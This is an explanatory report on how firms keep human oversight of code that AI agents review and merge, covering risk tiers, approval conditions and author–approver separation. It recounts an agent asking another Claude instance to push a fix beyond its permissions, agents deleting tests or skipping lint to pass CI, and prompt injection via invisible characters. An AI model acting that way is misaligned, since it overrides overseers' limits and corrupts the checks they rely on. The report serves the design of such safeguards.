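# Human oversight of code merged by AI agents: risk tiers, approval logs, audit sampling and invariant tests

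## How code is merged, and why one human approval per change stopped scaling

Most software companies keep their code in a repository, a shared store of files and the history of every change to them. Engineers propose changes to the main version rather than editing it directly. Automated tests run on each change, and a colleague reads and approves it before it is merged, or added to the main version. By 2026 several companies had let AI agents, programs built on language models that can read code, run tools and act on the results, approve some changes. No person has to read those changes before they go live. Human oversight then depends on rules about which changes an agent may approve, a log of each approval, later checks by people on some of the merged changes, and tests of properties that no change may break.

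### From pull request to production

Suppose an engineer at a firm with an online billing service wants to let customers download their old invoices. She, or an agent working for her, edits a copy of the code and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edited copy into the main version. Reviewers see it as a diff, which lists only the lines the change removes or adds.

Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), a set of checks that a server runs on every proposed change. CI builds the program, runs the tests and applies linters, tools that flag suspicious or badly formed code. CI catches only the problems its checks look for, and the author of a change can weaken those checks. GitHub's 2026 guide *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns that some agents get a failing change through by removing tests or skipping the lint step. It tells reviewers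 to block any change that weakens CI without explicit justification.

The change then needs approval. A file in the repository lists code owners, the people responsible for reviewing changes to each folder. The invoice feature touches the billing folder, so the request goes to the billing team. Their review is only mandatory if the repository has branch protection, settings that block a merge until specified checks have passed and specified approvals have been given. Anthropic's training page *AI in the PR review loop* says that before adding AI reviewers, teams should have branch protection that requires a code owner's approval.

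By the time a change is approved, other people's changes have usually landed in the main version. Two pull requests can each pass their tests and still break the program together, for example if one renames a function that the other calls. To catch such conflicts, a merge queue lines up approved changes and reruns the checks on each against the newest main version. The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a merge queue, according to the Japanese technology outlet @IT's summary of a post the team published in October 2026. But @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」* (2026) reports that thousands of changes merge in parallel in Anthropic's main repository, and a queue that locks the whole repository for each one cannot keep up. Anthropic has moved its effort to automated tests that run after the merge and before deployment.

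Engineers can merge code without releasing it to all users by wrapping new behaviour in a feature flag, a switch that turns it on for some users and off for others without a new release. Anthropic engineers added nearly 200 flags in a two-week sprint in August 2026 and released the riskiest changes to employees first, according to Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026). If the invoice download has a flag and stops working properly, the billing team can switch it off. If that isn't possible, someone can make a revert, a new change that undoes the earlier one. A revert fully repairs a broken button, but after a leak it can only stop further exposure, and a customer may already have read someone else's invoices.

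### Why a second person

The usual rule is that someone other than the author approves each change. When Anthropic launched a product in November 2026 that lets agents do some of the approving, it wrote, "Most teams want a person to approve every change", as quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*.

One purpose of the rule is to catch defects. In the invoice example, a reviewer might notice that the code behind the download link takes an invoice number from the web address without checking whose invoice it is. The tests all pass because none of them covers a customer requesting another customer's invoice. GitHub considers a missing permission check in code that the tests never reach more dangerous than the obvious mistakes that CI stops.

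The rule also prevents anyone from merging a change alone, so a dishonest engineer, or a thief with an engineer's password, needs a second person's approval to merge a harmful one. This protection depends more on the reviewer's independence than on their skill, and outside auditors care about it more than any other part of the rule.

The second purpose is harder to define for agents, because two agents may have separate accounts and still pass work to each other. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes a case at the company in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (2026). An agent that investigated incidents could read production logs, write documents and post in company channels, but could not deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it contacted another Claude instance that could write code and, unprompted, asked it over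 Slack to push the fix. A human review gate caught the attempt. Clinton concluded that the boundary has to enclose what an agent can reach, including other agents, and that instructions to the model are no substitute.

The Claude Code team gives a different list of purposes for review, which @IT summarizes as finding problems before release and spreading an understanding of the code through the team. The team has largely stopped relying on review for the second purpose. No member understands all of Claude Code, and the team thinks nobody needs to, since Claude can write an up-to-date explanation of any part in minutes. The list's omission of separation of powers matters to anyone replacing human approval, because an agent that finds more bugs than a colleague would has taken over only one of the colleague's jobs in review.

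### More changes than reviewers

Requiring one human approval per change was workable while people typed the code. Anthropic (2026), explaining why it replaced its source-control system, says that it merged about 2,500 changes a day on average in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. Willison (2026), in a commentary also titled *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart as showing around 1,000 merges on a weekday in January, about 3,000 in late May, about 17,000 in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. So "over 30,000" looks more like the peak than a September average. The unit also changed during this period, from pull requests to the "change requests" of a new in-house review system, and the two may not be the same size. Even using the early September figure, daily merges grew more than fivefold in a little over three months.

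The automated checks came under strain as well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the company's CI jobs grew 25-fold over six months. Anthropic is an extreme case, since it makes the tool and has a strong incentive to use it heavily. Honeycomb, a monitoring-software firm, is a more ordinary one. Its *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74 as AI came to write more than four-fifths of new code, and that incidents rose roughly in proportion. GitHub says that more than one in five code reviews across its platform now involves an agent.

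The best measurements of how this affects reviewers come from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a mid-sized business-software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The unnamed firm supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

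By April 2026, pull request volume was 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each faced about twice the load. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The reviews that people still did also became thinner. He and colleagues separate substantive reviews, in which a person wrote at least one comment, from silent approvals, in which nobody did:

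| Share of all pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Substantive human review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Almost all of the loss was in reviews with comments. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but roughly doubled their approvals without comments. People seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful reading and met the extra demand by approving changes without it.

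Some of the fall was deliberate, because late in the period the firm began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the firm's "created by AI" label were as likely as the rest to get a human review. The labelled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge. Revert rates stayed flat, although He and colleagues warn that many defects never lead to a revert.

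People can still approve every change at a fairly high volume. In the August sprint that Help Net Security describes, Anthropic's team merged more than 3,000 changes in two weeks to make claude.ai faster. People approved each one, and the team reported no customer-facing incident. However, the work was unusually easy to check because Claude had numerical speed targets and a CI check rejected any change that made a measured piece of code slower again. It is also unknown how long people spent on each approval, which evidence from elsewhere suggests is the most important question.

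### What a human approval was worth

Doubts about approvals predate coding agents. Voss's *The Merge Is the Signature* describes a study of code reviews in five large projects, presented at ICSME 2024, a software maintenance conference. Reviewers approved 64.7% of pull requests without commenting. Pull request authors were also more likely to push further commits after a silent approval than after one with comments, so some approvals were for an earlier version of the code than the one merged. People wrote much of that code by hand, so the figure is best read as describing the review habits teams already had when agents arrived.

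Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reports that only 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive review comments before it put AI reviewers on nearly all of them, and 54% did afterward. At that time, the tool could comment on pull requests but not approve them.

The newer measurements come mostly from open-source projects, where anyone can inspect the records. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted reviews on about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, and 59% of the rest were reviewed only by agents, which means a person left a recorded review on about 16% of the total. Duma and colleagues caution that maintainers may read a change without recording a review.

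Other samples show much higher review rates. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories for AI research and counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than the author had filed a formal review. The rate stayed at about 80% for pull requests with no sign of AI use. It was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently contributors who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Much of the difference between 16% and 80% comes from which repositories and pull requests each paper counted, and neither figure will apply to a company with branch protection switched on.

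Some evidence also suggests that reviewers scrutinize the wrong changes. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) covers, changes that people wrote with AI help passed faster and with less scrutiny when they came from contributors with little stake in the code than when they came from core members. The paper suggests that such changes may mostly be easy ones. The sources disagree on how hard reviewers work when they do engage. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code, whereas He and colleagues found no difference in rounds at their firm.

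All of these studies count traces of review. None of them planted known bugs and measured how many the reviewers caught, so they don't show how much protection a typical approval gives. A silent approval may follow twenty minutes of reading, but Voss complains that a careful reading, a quick glance and an automatic merge rule all leave the same mark in the history. Reviewers can also read a change and miss the problem. The only rollback that caused an incident during the trial in Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* traced back to a change that a person had reviewed and approved. By 2026, the human approval that companies were actually getting was often just a click, and that is the fair comparison for an agent's approval.

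### The four parts

Clinton describes four controls that Anthropic uses together, in place of one human approval per change, for code that Claude reviews and merges. He says generally that each of his controls addresses at least one of three threats: a hijacked agent, poisoned third-party code, or a greater number of ordinary vulnerabilities. Risk tiers sort the codebase by how much harm a bad change could do. Entire codebases still require strict human approval under this system, to keep an agent from approving changes where a single mistake would do too much harm. An approval record logs the signals and reasoning behind each approval so that people can trace and explain the decision later. People also audit a sample of changes, weighted toward riskier ones, to expose an approving agent that keeps making the same kind of mistake, since the pattern may not show in any single approval. Invariant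 tests check properties that must hold after every change, such as "user A can never read user B's data". They are meant to catch changes that looked reasonable to every reviewer but break a basic rule, and they trigger additional manual review.

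## Sorting code and changes into risk tiers

A risk tier sets how much human approval a change needs before it merges. A firm that lets agents approve changes can assign tiers by sorting its code, so that any change to the billing folder needs a person's approval, whatever the change does. This mostly captures how much harm a mistake in that part of the code could do. The firm can also sort the changes themselves, so that a reworded label merges without a person's approval but new payment logic doesn't. This mostly captures how likely a change is to contain a mistake. Most firms that have published their rules do some of both.

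### Tiering the codebase

The coarsest way to tier code is by whole repository. At Anthropic, people still review what Clinton calls "regulated or truly critical code". Teams can also tier by folder. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) describes a setting that lets an administrator choose files or folders and require a set number of approvals from a named team, in one repository or across the company.

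In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu says that a code owner manually reviews the most critical changes to the core of the product, while Claude increasingly reviews changes to the outer layers on its own. The system prompt, the standing instructions Claude Code gives the model, has an owner who must approve every change. Over more than six months, the team found files where Claude's review was catching "100% of the issues" and stopped having humans review them. That figure can only cover issues somebody noticed, so a file could lose human review despite having a kind of bug that both Claude and the human reviewers missed.

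Teams can use a blocklist of sensitive files that always need a person's approval, or an allowlist of paths where agents can approve changes. cubic's *Auto approval*, the documentation of an AI code review product, describes both. The two differ most on code that nobody has classified. If an engineer creates a new folder for refunds, agents can approve changes to it under a blocklist until someone remembers to add the folder, whereas under an allowlist those changes go to a person. Forgetting to update the allowlist leads to some unnecessary reviews.

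To draw up its list of paths that should always require human review, Rewind, a company that backs up other firms' data, had an AI model scan each repository and propose candidates, such as code that handles passwords or keeps customers' data apart. According to *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026), people then audited the proposals one repository at a time, rejected some and added paths the model had missed. Rewind chose not to use one template for every repository because a change that is safe in a generated code library may be dangerous in a service that handles credentials.

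Meta once used lists of expert-picked paths to decide which changes to hold back during code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when an outage would do unusual damage. It later moved away from them. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) report in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* that the lists reflected individual experts' perceptions of risk and needed constant manual updating. The lists were also imprecise, since an edit to a comment, which has no effect on how the program runs, counted as risky if it was in a risky file. Firms can only fix this imprecision by looking at the change itself.

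### Fixed criteria for a change

Ona, which sells software for running coding agents, uses a short checklist. Under the policy in Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, an agent can approve a pull request only if it meets all six criteria:

- It adds and deletes fewer than 1,000 lines in total.
- It leaves protobuf definitions alone. These describe the messages that services send each other.
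- It contains no database migration, a script that alters how a database stores its data.
- It doesn't change infrastructure or CI configuration.
- It doesn't change authentication or authorization logic, which decides who can log in and what they may do.
- It doesn't change audit logging or monitoring.

A person reviews any pull request that fails any of these criteria or in which the agent finds something else that a person should review. Engineers can't classify their own changes, because they would benefit from calling them low-risk. A person still clicks the merge button on approved changes.

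A checklist like this is easy to explain, and an engineer can predict how it will treat a change. A script can do some of the checks, such as counting lines and spotting a migration file. But login logic can sit in a file with any name, so Ona's agent has to read the code to check for it.

The size limit is the most doubtful item. Vercel, a web-hosting company, similarly treats any pull request touching 100 or more files as high-risk. Rewind caps changes at around 10,000 lines, but North insists that the cap has nothing to do with risk and only reflects how much code a reviewer can hold in mind at once. The evidence tends to support him. Kurup (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, built models to predict risky changes from the diff alone and tested them on data from Amazon's Prime Video and a public dataset. Counts of lines added and deleted were noisy predictors,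 while the structural complexity of the code was a much stronger one. A size limit is still defensible as a way to keep changes small enough to review well, but meeting it is very little evidence that a change is safe.

### A model that reads the diff

The Claude Code team's own account, Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes a classifier that decides whether a change needs no person, one or two. Some paths always need a person. The tiers, with the examples given in the Japanese summary of the post, @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, are:

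| Tier | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal-only features, additions controlled by a feature flag | None, if the automated review and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and changes to sensitive areas such as caching, the auto-updater and system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a small number of cases that always need two people | Two |

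A second classifier can then add a human reviewer whom the tier doesn't require, so a change that the first classifier put in too low a tier may still get enough review. That is more likely if the two classifiers are very different, since classifiers that share a model may make the same mistakes. This scheme still requires one human reviewer for an ordinary product change, which makes it stricter than some of the others.

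Vercel has only two tiers. HIGH covers authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. LOW covers interface changes, styling, tests, documentation, refactors (rewrites meant to leave behaviour unchanged) and features behind flags that are off. A language model reads the title, description and diff. It must quote the lines it is relying on and explain its reasoning before it chooses a label, so that a reassuring title counts for less than the code. The model's label is overridden by the 100-file limit and by a requirement that a person review any path with a designated code owner.

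Vercel says it tuned the model to prefer false HIGHs over false LOWs, but it also has the model choose LOW when it finds no evidence of risk in the code, which makes false LOWs more likely. Ona's checklist requires a change to qualify for agent approval, whereas Vercel allows agent approval unless the model finds a reason to withhold it. This difference matters most for changes whose danger isn't visible in the diff.

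Customer.io, which sends messages on behalf of other businesses, grades code changes in three steps, according to Bates in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*. The system first measures complexity from the number of lines and files changed and the boundaries between components that the change crosses. It then raises the grade according to the most dangerous area touched, so a change to both documentation and permissions counts as a permissions change. Last, it considers evidence of safety, such as tests, feature flags and rollback plans. Tests can raise the system's confidence in a complicated change without making the change count as simple.

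Each change falls into one of three classes. Routine changes, such as documentation, configuration files and minor updates, need basic evidence. Structural changes, such as a refactor across several components, need strong evidence. Critical changes to architecture or infrastructure, or ones that break compatibility, go to a person however strong the evidence is.

Rewind uses more than a dozen AI reviewers, each checking a change for one kind of problem, such as a migration that could lock a database or a leak between customers. A conventional program then uses their findings to grade the change LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH and decide whether the bot can approve it. The program always requires a person to approve changes to paths that touch authentication, authorization, secrets or encryption, and anything that changes who may approve future changes. The models can still miss a problem, but they can't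 override the program's rules, and engineers can read its code to see why it approved a change.

### A score learned from past incidents

A firm can measure which changes have been dangerous before, instead of asking a model which ones look dangerous. Meta's Diff Risk Score uses past changes and records of which ones caused production incidents to estimate how likely a new change is to cause one. The baseline for comparison is holding back a random 10% of changes, which would stop about 10% of those that cause incidents. Abreu and colleagues compared two main approaches on historical data. The first was logistic regression, a standard statistical method, using around a dozen features such as the number of files modified, the author's experience with them and whether the code belonged to a critical service. The second was a language model that Meta had trained on its own past changes and then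 on which of them had caused incidents.

| Riskiest changes held back | Incident-causing changes caught by the regression | Caught by the trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

The figures in the last column come from multiplying out the relative gains reported in the paper. Both methods beat chance easily, but the half of changes rated safer still included about 11% of those that later caused incidents. Without training on incidents, classifiers built on the same language models caught fewer incidents than the regression did. Those models were from the Code Llama generation, so newer ones may do better, but a firm shouldn't assume that a model that is good at interpreting code can also predict which changes tend to break the firm's systems.

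Meta (2025) reports that the score had 19 uses by August 2025. The biggest step since then is RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that approves and merges some changes with no human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that depend on a change's source. A change written by a person must score among the safest 5% to qualify by default. The threshold is the safest 20% for AI-generated changes, and the safest 50% for those from approved "runbooks", preset prompts that each do one routine job such as deleting unused code.

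People face the strictest threshold, probably because Meta can learn how often a runbook goes wrong from the thousands of similar changes it makes, while an engineer may do something new each time. Scripts that apply a fully specified rewrite without a language model skip the score and the AI review of each change, because people have already approved the script.

The score alone is never enough for the other agent-written changes. An AI reviewer must also place every part of the change in a safe category, such as formatting or added tests, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and any sign of risk sends the change to a person. Meta also excludes whole areas, including open-source code and code subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on company accounts. These exclusions matter because the score estimates how likely an incident is, not how serious it would be. It doesn't distinguish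 a brief outage from a wrong set of accounts, so a firm that relied on it alone could approve changes that cause rare mistakes with enormous consequences. One organisation within Meta has relaxed the score threshold for agent-written changes so far that it effectively relies on the AI reviewer instead.

Few firms have Meta's incident history. Kurup's models are a less demanding option because they work without data on individual developers or long project histories. On average, they found 83% of risky changes. Their F1 score of 0.81, which accounts for both missed problems and false alarms, implies that about four in five of the changes they flagged were risky.

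### When a human review is worth its cost

All these methods are ways of deciding whether a change deserves a person's time. The trade-off fits in one line of ordinary expected-value reasoning. A firm should require a human review when

p × s × L > c

Here p is the chance that the change contains a harmful defect that the automated checks missed, s is the chance that the reviewer catches such a defect, L is the loss if the defect gets through, and c is the cost of the review. The left side is the average loss the review prevents.

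Suppose p is 0.2%, s is 0.3 and a review costs $60. The review is then worth doing only if a defect would cost more than $100,000. If a defect would cost $50,000, the review prevents an average loss of 0.002 × 0.3 × $50,000 = $30. If the defect could expose customers' records and cost $5 million, the review prevents an average loss of $3,000, fifty times what it costs.

The same calculation can justify a second reviewer. If the first catches 30% of defects and the second independently catches 30% of the rest, the second prevents another $2,100 in losses on average in the $5 million case. Two colleagues with the same habits would miss more of the same defects, but even a tenth of that benefit would cover the $60 cost of the review. On the $50,000 change, a second reviewer would be even harder to justify than the first.

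The review cost c is the term that firms can measure best. It includes the reviewer's time and the author's wait, which can be the larger part. At Ona, the median wait for a first approval was 2 hours 49 minutes before an agent took over low-risk changes.

Large firms can estimate p by tracing failures to the changes that caused them. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed technology company that does this for outages, with tens of thousands of pull requests a day. If people reviewed the old changes, the records include only the defects that remained after review, a rate of p × (1 − s). With s at 0.3, a true p of 0.2% would appear as 0.14%. The gap grows with s. If reviewers caught 90% of defects, the risk without review would be ten times the recorded rate.

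Smaller firms mostly lack the data to estimate p. Vercel saw no reverts among 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review, and calculated that the true revert rate was probably below 0.6%. That result is consistent with a p of 0.2%, but also with a p of 0.6%, which would cut the break-even loss from $100,000 to about $33,000. Reverts are also an imperfect measure of harmful defects.

For code where a failure would lose $5 million, skipping the review only makes sense if p is below 0.004%. To be 95% confident that it has met that target, a team needs about 75,000 changes with no failures (as a rule of thumb, three divided by the target rate). Hardly any team will make that many changes to its payment code, so a clean record there can't justify dropping human review the way it can for interface text.

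The least known quantity is s, because the studies of human review didn't plant bugs to measure it. The published accounts of tiering rely on hindsight instead. Adams and colleagues say in a footnote that domain experts examined all the production incidents among RADAR-reviewed changes. The wording is unclear, but the experts seem to have thought that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If that's right, s was close to zero for the defects that got through Meta's automated checks. The footnote gives no count of incidents, and Meta was assessing its own system, so this is weak evidence that s is very low elsewhere. A reviewer who knows why a billing rule exists may catch a mistake that general-purpose checks would miss.

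Estimates of L are usually guesses, especially for a leak the firm has never had. A rough guess is often enough, because losses across a codebase may differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and an error of a factor of two changes the decision only near the break-even point. A firm can also lower L by planning for rollback. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) explains that Meta lets engineers clear the warning on their own high-risk changes with a plan for safe rollback, such as a feature flag. This keeps the loss from many defects small, but not the loss from a data leak.

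The formula also assumes that defects are accidents that occur at a steady rate, but an attacker with a stolen account will choose a change that gets past the checks. A firm can't estimate p for such attacks from past incidents, so it may want a second person to review sensitive code even where the formula gives less than $60.

### Why under-tiering costs more

Under-tiering means placing a risky change in a tier that requires too little human review. In the worked example, reviewing the $50,000 change costs $60 and prevents an average loss of $30, for a net cost of $30. Under-tiering the $5 million change so that it skips review saves $60 but fails to prevent an average loss of $3,000, for a net cost of $2,940, about a hundred times as much.

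So a classifier shouldn't simply choose the most likely tier. If those are the only two kinds of change, a person should review any change with more than about a 1% chance of being the harmful kind. Even a change that a model rates as 95% likely to be harmless should go to a reviewer.

Vercel's figures show how hard that is to achieve. Its classifier marks 92% of security pull requests and 93% of those affecting data integrity as HIGH, which leaves 8% and 7% in the lower tier. Some are probably harmless edits in a sensitive area, and some will reach a person anyway because the path has a code owner. But if even a few are dangerous, they matter more than the 0.2% of styling changes that Vercel marks HIGH by mistake.

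Firms are also more likely to hear about changes tiered too high than changes tiered too low. An engineer stuck waiting for an unnecessary review can complain, and Vercel provides an "Incorrect?" link for this, but nobody has the same reason to report a change that merged too easily. A firm that adjusts its classifier in response to complaints will therefore tend to assign lower tiers over time. To find the changes it tiered too low, it would have to audit approvals that nobody objected to.

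Sending every change to a person is also unsafe, because s falls for the dangerous change if a hundred trivial ones have made reviewers skim. Meta has some evidence that extra attention changes what people do when it is reserved for the riskiest changes. In a randomized trial on more than 15,000 changes among the riskiest 5%, Paraspatki and colleagues assigned an additional reviewer and showed authors a warning if they tried to merge without resolving the risk. Authors and reviewers made more comments and revisions, and the share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while review time grew by only 0.45%. The threshold is based on Meta's own risk score, so the result doesn't show that fewer incidents followed.

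### Where tiers go wrong

Small changes can have wide effects. North describes a 12-line migration that adds an index to a table of 50 million rows, which can lock the table and take the service down, whereas 3,000 lines of automatically regenerated code may carry almost no risk. A rule about migrations catches that case, but danger is harder to detect when it lies in code that the diff doesn't show. Bates describes a developer who passed an existing data object to an outside service to find inactive users. The job needed only an ID, a count and a date, but the object also contained the full user record, including names and email addresses, and the service stored everything it received. The types were correct and the tests passed. Customer.io's system caught the leak by tracing what the object contained, which a classifier given only the changed lines could not have done.

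Updates to shared libraries raise the same problem. Many of Rewind's low-risk pull requests change one line to adopt a new version of an internal library. North considers them safe because the code was reviewed in the library's own repository. That is reasonable if the review was strict enough for the most sensitive service that uses the library. But if the library is in a low tier, its code can reach a high-tier service without a person reading it in either repository. Configuration changes can also be riskier than their tier suggests. Meta says they are a large source of its incidents, after code changes, yet Customer.io lists configuration files as routine. The two companies may mean different kinds of file, so a firm that plans to treat configuration as routine should check what its own files control.

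Risk can also build up over several pull requests. Suppose the flawed invoice download had arrived in two. The first adds a function that fetches an invoice without checking whose it is, and it looks harmless because nothing uses the function yet. A week later, the second adds only a download button and a call to that existing function. Each could pass as low-risk on its own. Feature flags make this easier, because both Vercel and the Claude Code team put some flagged work in their lowest tier. A whole feature could be merged that way and reach customers when someone turns on the flag. Reviewing the feature again before then would remove much of this risk.

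Size limits also encourage engineers to split changes. Stark says that engineers at Ona now write smaller, more focused pull requests because large ones are more likely to need human review. This usually helps reviewers, but a 1,500-line change can also become two changes that both fall under the limit, and the published rules at Ona, Vercel and Rewind grade each pull request separately. Meta caps how many changes each runbook can merge per day, which limits the spread of a repeated mistake but doesn't detect changes that are dangerous only in combination.

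Authors may also try to influence the classifier, for instance by hiding instructions to the model in invisible characters. Vercel strips those characters and never lets the agent approve pull requests from untrusted authors. It says the worst a successful attack could do is get one low-risk pull request approved, which seems too optimistic, because an attacker would try to get a dangerous change labelled LOW. Only the fixed rules and the ordinary automated checks could then block it.

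The tier rules are often files in the repository, and an agent that can approve changes to them can expand its own authority. ITPro reports that Anthropic's Claude Approvals product works from such a policy file. Rewind has code owners for its policy file, and its bot can't edit its own policy or prompts. Ona requires its head of product design and engineering to approve any change to the criteria, the evaluation logic or the agent's prompt, and treats a switch to another AI model as a policy change. Treating it that way is sensible because a new model can grade the same diff differently under the same written rules. Less obvious files should be protected too. According to @IT, code owners on the Claude Code team use a file called REVIEW.md to tell the AI reviewer what matters in their code. The file looks like documentation, which is a low-tier category, but an edit to it could weaken every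 later review.

Finally, code can become more dangerous while its tier stays the same. An internal tool might start as a low-risk convenience for staff and later handle customers' refunds, without any single change that seems to call for a higher tier. Lists of paths are especially prone to this because someone has to remember to revise them. Meta's rules for runbooks partly update themselves, because each runbook must have had no production incidents and few reverts over the previous 60 days. Meta also permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents. But these rules respond only after something has gone wrong. To catch the refund tool earlier, a firm would have to review a service's tier whenever the service gains new users, data or permissions, even if its code hasn't changed.

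## How an agent gains and loses the authority to approve

Tier rules determine which changes can merge without a person's approval. They don't show that the approving agent is good at spotting problems, or that it reviewed the version of the code that merges. Companies therefore put conditions on each approval and test the agent before its approvals count. Most have published less about when they would take that authority away.

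### Conditions on each approval

On the Claude Code team, a change goes through several checks before approval. Claude first runs the tests, the build and the linter. A second agent then reads the diff without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code, because a reviewer that had read it might adopt the first agent's mistaken assumptions. After the pull request opens, it must pass the required CI checks and go through two more reviews, one for bugs and one for security. Wang explains that in the bug review, several agents search the change in parallel and others vote on whether each finding is real. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.

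The voting mainly prevents false alarms. Clinton says that Anthropic's agents must also write a proof that a finding is valid, and Anthropic reported in March 2026 that its engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. That figure doesn't cover missed bugs, because a bug that no searching agent noticed never goes to a vote.

*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a similar division of labour. Up to seven agents each review one subject, such as security, performance or documentation. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings and judges how serious each one is. The system approves clean code and blocks changes with serious problems. If the coordinator wrongly downgrades a security flaw, the system may not block the change, even though the security agent found the flaw.

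"No open findings" can also mean that no review took place. According to a version of Anthropic's Code Review documentation from before the company offered an approving agent, the review's status check always ends as "neutral", whether the review found a serious bug, crashed or ran out of time, so it never blocks a merge. Reviews stop when a customer reaches its monthly spending cap. A team that wants findings to block merges has to write its own CI step to read the number of serious findings from the report. That step should also confirm that a review of the latest version finished.

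Cursor, an AI code editor company, describes a subtler gap in *PR Routing & Approval*, the documentation for its approving agent. The approving agent waits up to about eight minutes for the reviewing agents and doesn't approve if one is still running. But if a reviewer skipped the latest commit (a saved set of edits) or never started on it, the approving agent decides without that review. Teams can set Bugbot, Cursor's bug-finding reviewer, to run only once per pull request, so the agent might approve the fifth commit when Bugbot has reviewed only the first. By default, the approving agent's own status check also passes when the agent declines to approve, so a team that relied on that check alone would let declined changes through.

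Refusing too often does less damage than approving too often, because a mistaken refusal leads to an unnecessary human review. In *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user describes a low-risk pull request that the agent wouldn't approve because Bugbot's usual comment was missing, even though Bugbot's check had passed.

Products also differ in who can clear a finding. By default, cubic blocks approval while any issue is open, but an issue stops blocking once someone resolves its thread or replies that it is wrong. The pull request's author or a coding agent working on the change can do this. Under cubic's recommended policy, the approving agent checks the reply against the diff and can still ask for human review. Under the "Always" policy, closing the last thread is enough for approval unless another rule prevents it, so an agent could write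 a change, dismiss the objections to it and get it approved.

Repeated reviews can also let a flawed change through. Suppose a reviewer notices a particular flaw in 90% of its readings, and the author keeps resubmitting the change without fixing it. If the readings are independent, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, after three rounds, and 65% after ten. Keeping each finding open until someone shows it is fixed prevents this. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's commentary on the Claude Code team's process, the team also limits the number of rounds. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds overnight, and the reviewer now stops after three and asks the author to rethink.

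### Keeping the author and the approver apart

The oldest condition is that authors can't approve their own work. Even before AI reviewers arrived, a developer could get around this by having a script approve a pull request and merge it without anyone else looking. GitHub (2022) added a setting that stops GitHub Actions, its automation service, from approving pull requests. It still allowed these approvals by default so that existing setups would keep working.

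AI reviewers can create the same loophole. Anthropic's training page warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval toward the required number. A firm that wants to guarantee a person's approval therefore has to give every path a code owner and make sure the owners are people. The page also says to cancel approvals when new commits arrive, turn off every way to bypass the rules, and keep the owners' credentials away from agents. Charlie Labs, a vendor with its own coding agent, explains that GitHub can't distinguish an agent using someone's account from that person.

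Agents often work through a person's account. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a command, /ship, that opens a pull request under the developer's name, reviews it, fixes the findings it classifies as valid and watches the request for up to seven days. If another Claude agent then approves the change, GitHub records a human author and a separate approver, so comparing account names wouldn't reveal that Claude both wrote and approved the change.

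Separate accounts also didn't stop Anthropic's incident-response agent from asking another agent to push a fix, and only a human review gate caught the attempt. If the fix had belonged to a tier that agents can approve alone, the second agent could have proposed it and a third could have approved it, each within its own permissions. A firm therefore has to work out what its agents can do together before it lets any of them approve. Anthropic still lets its agents contact each other, and they now routinely do so on Slack. Clinton advises keeping such coordination in the channels that people use.

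### How Copilot and Claude got the power to approve

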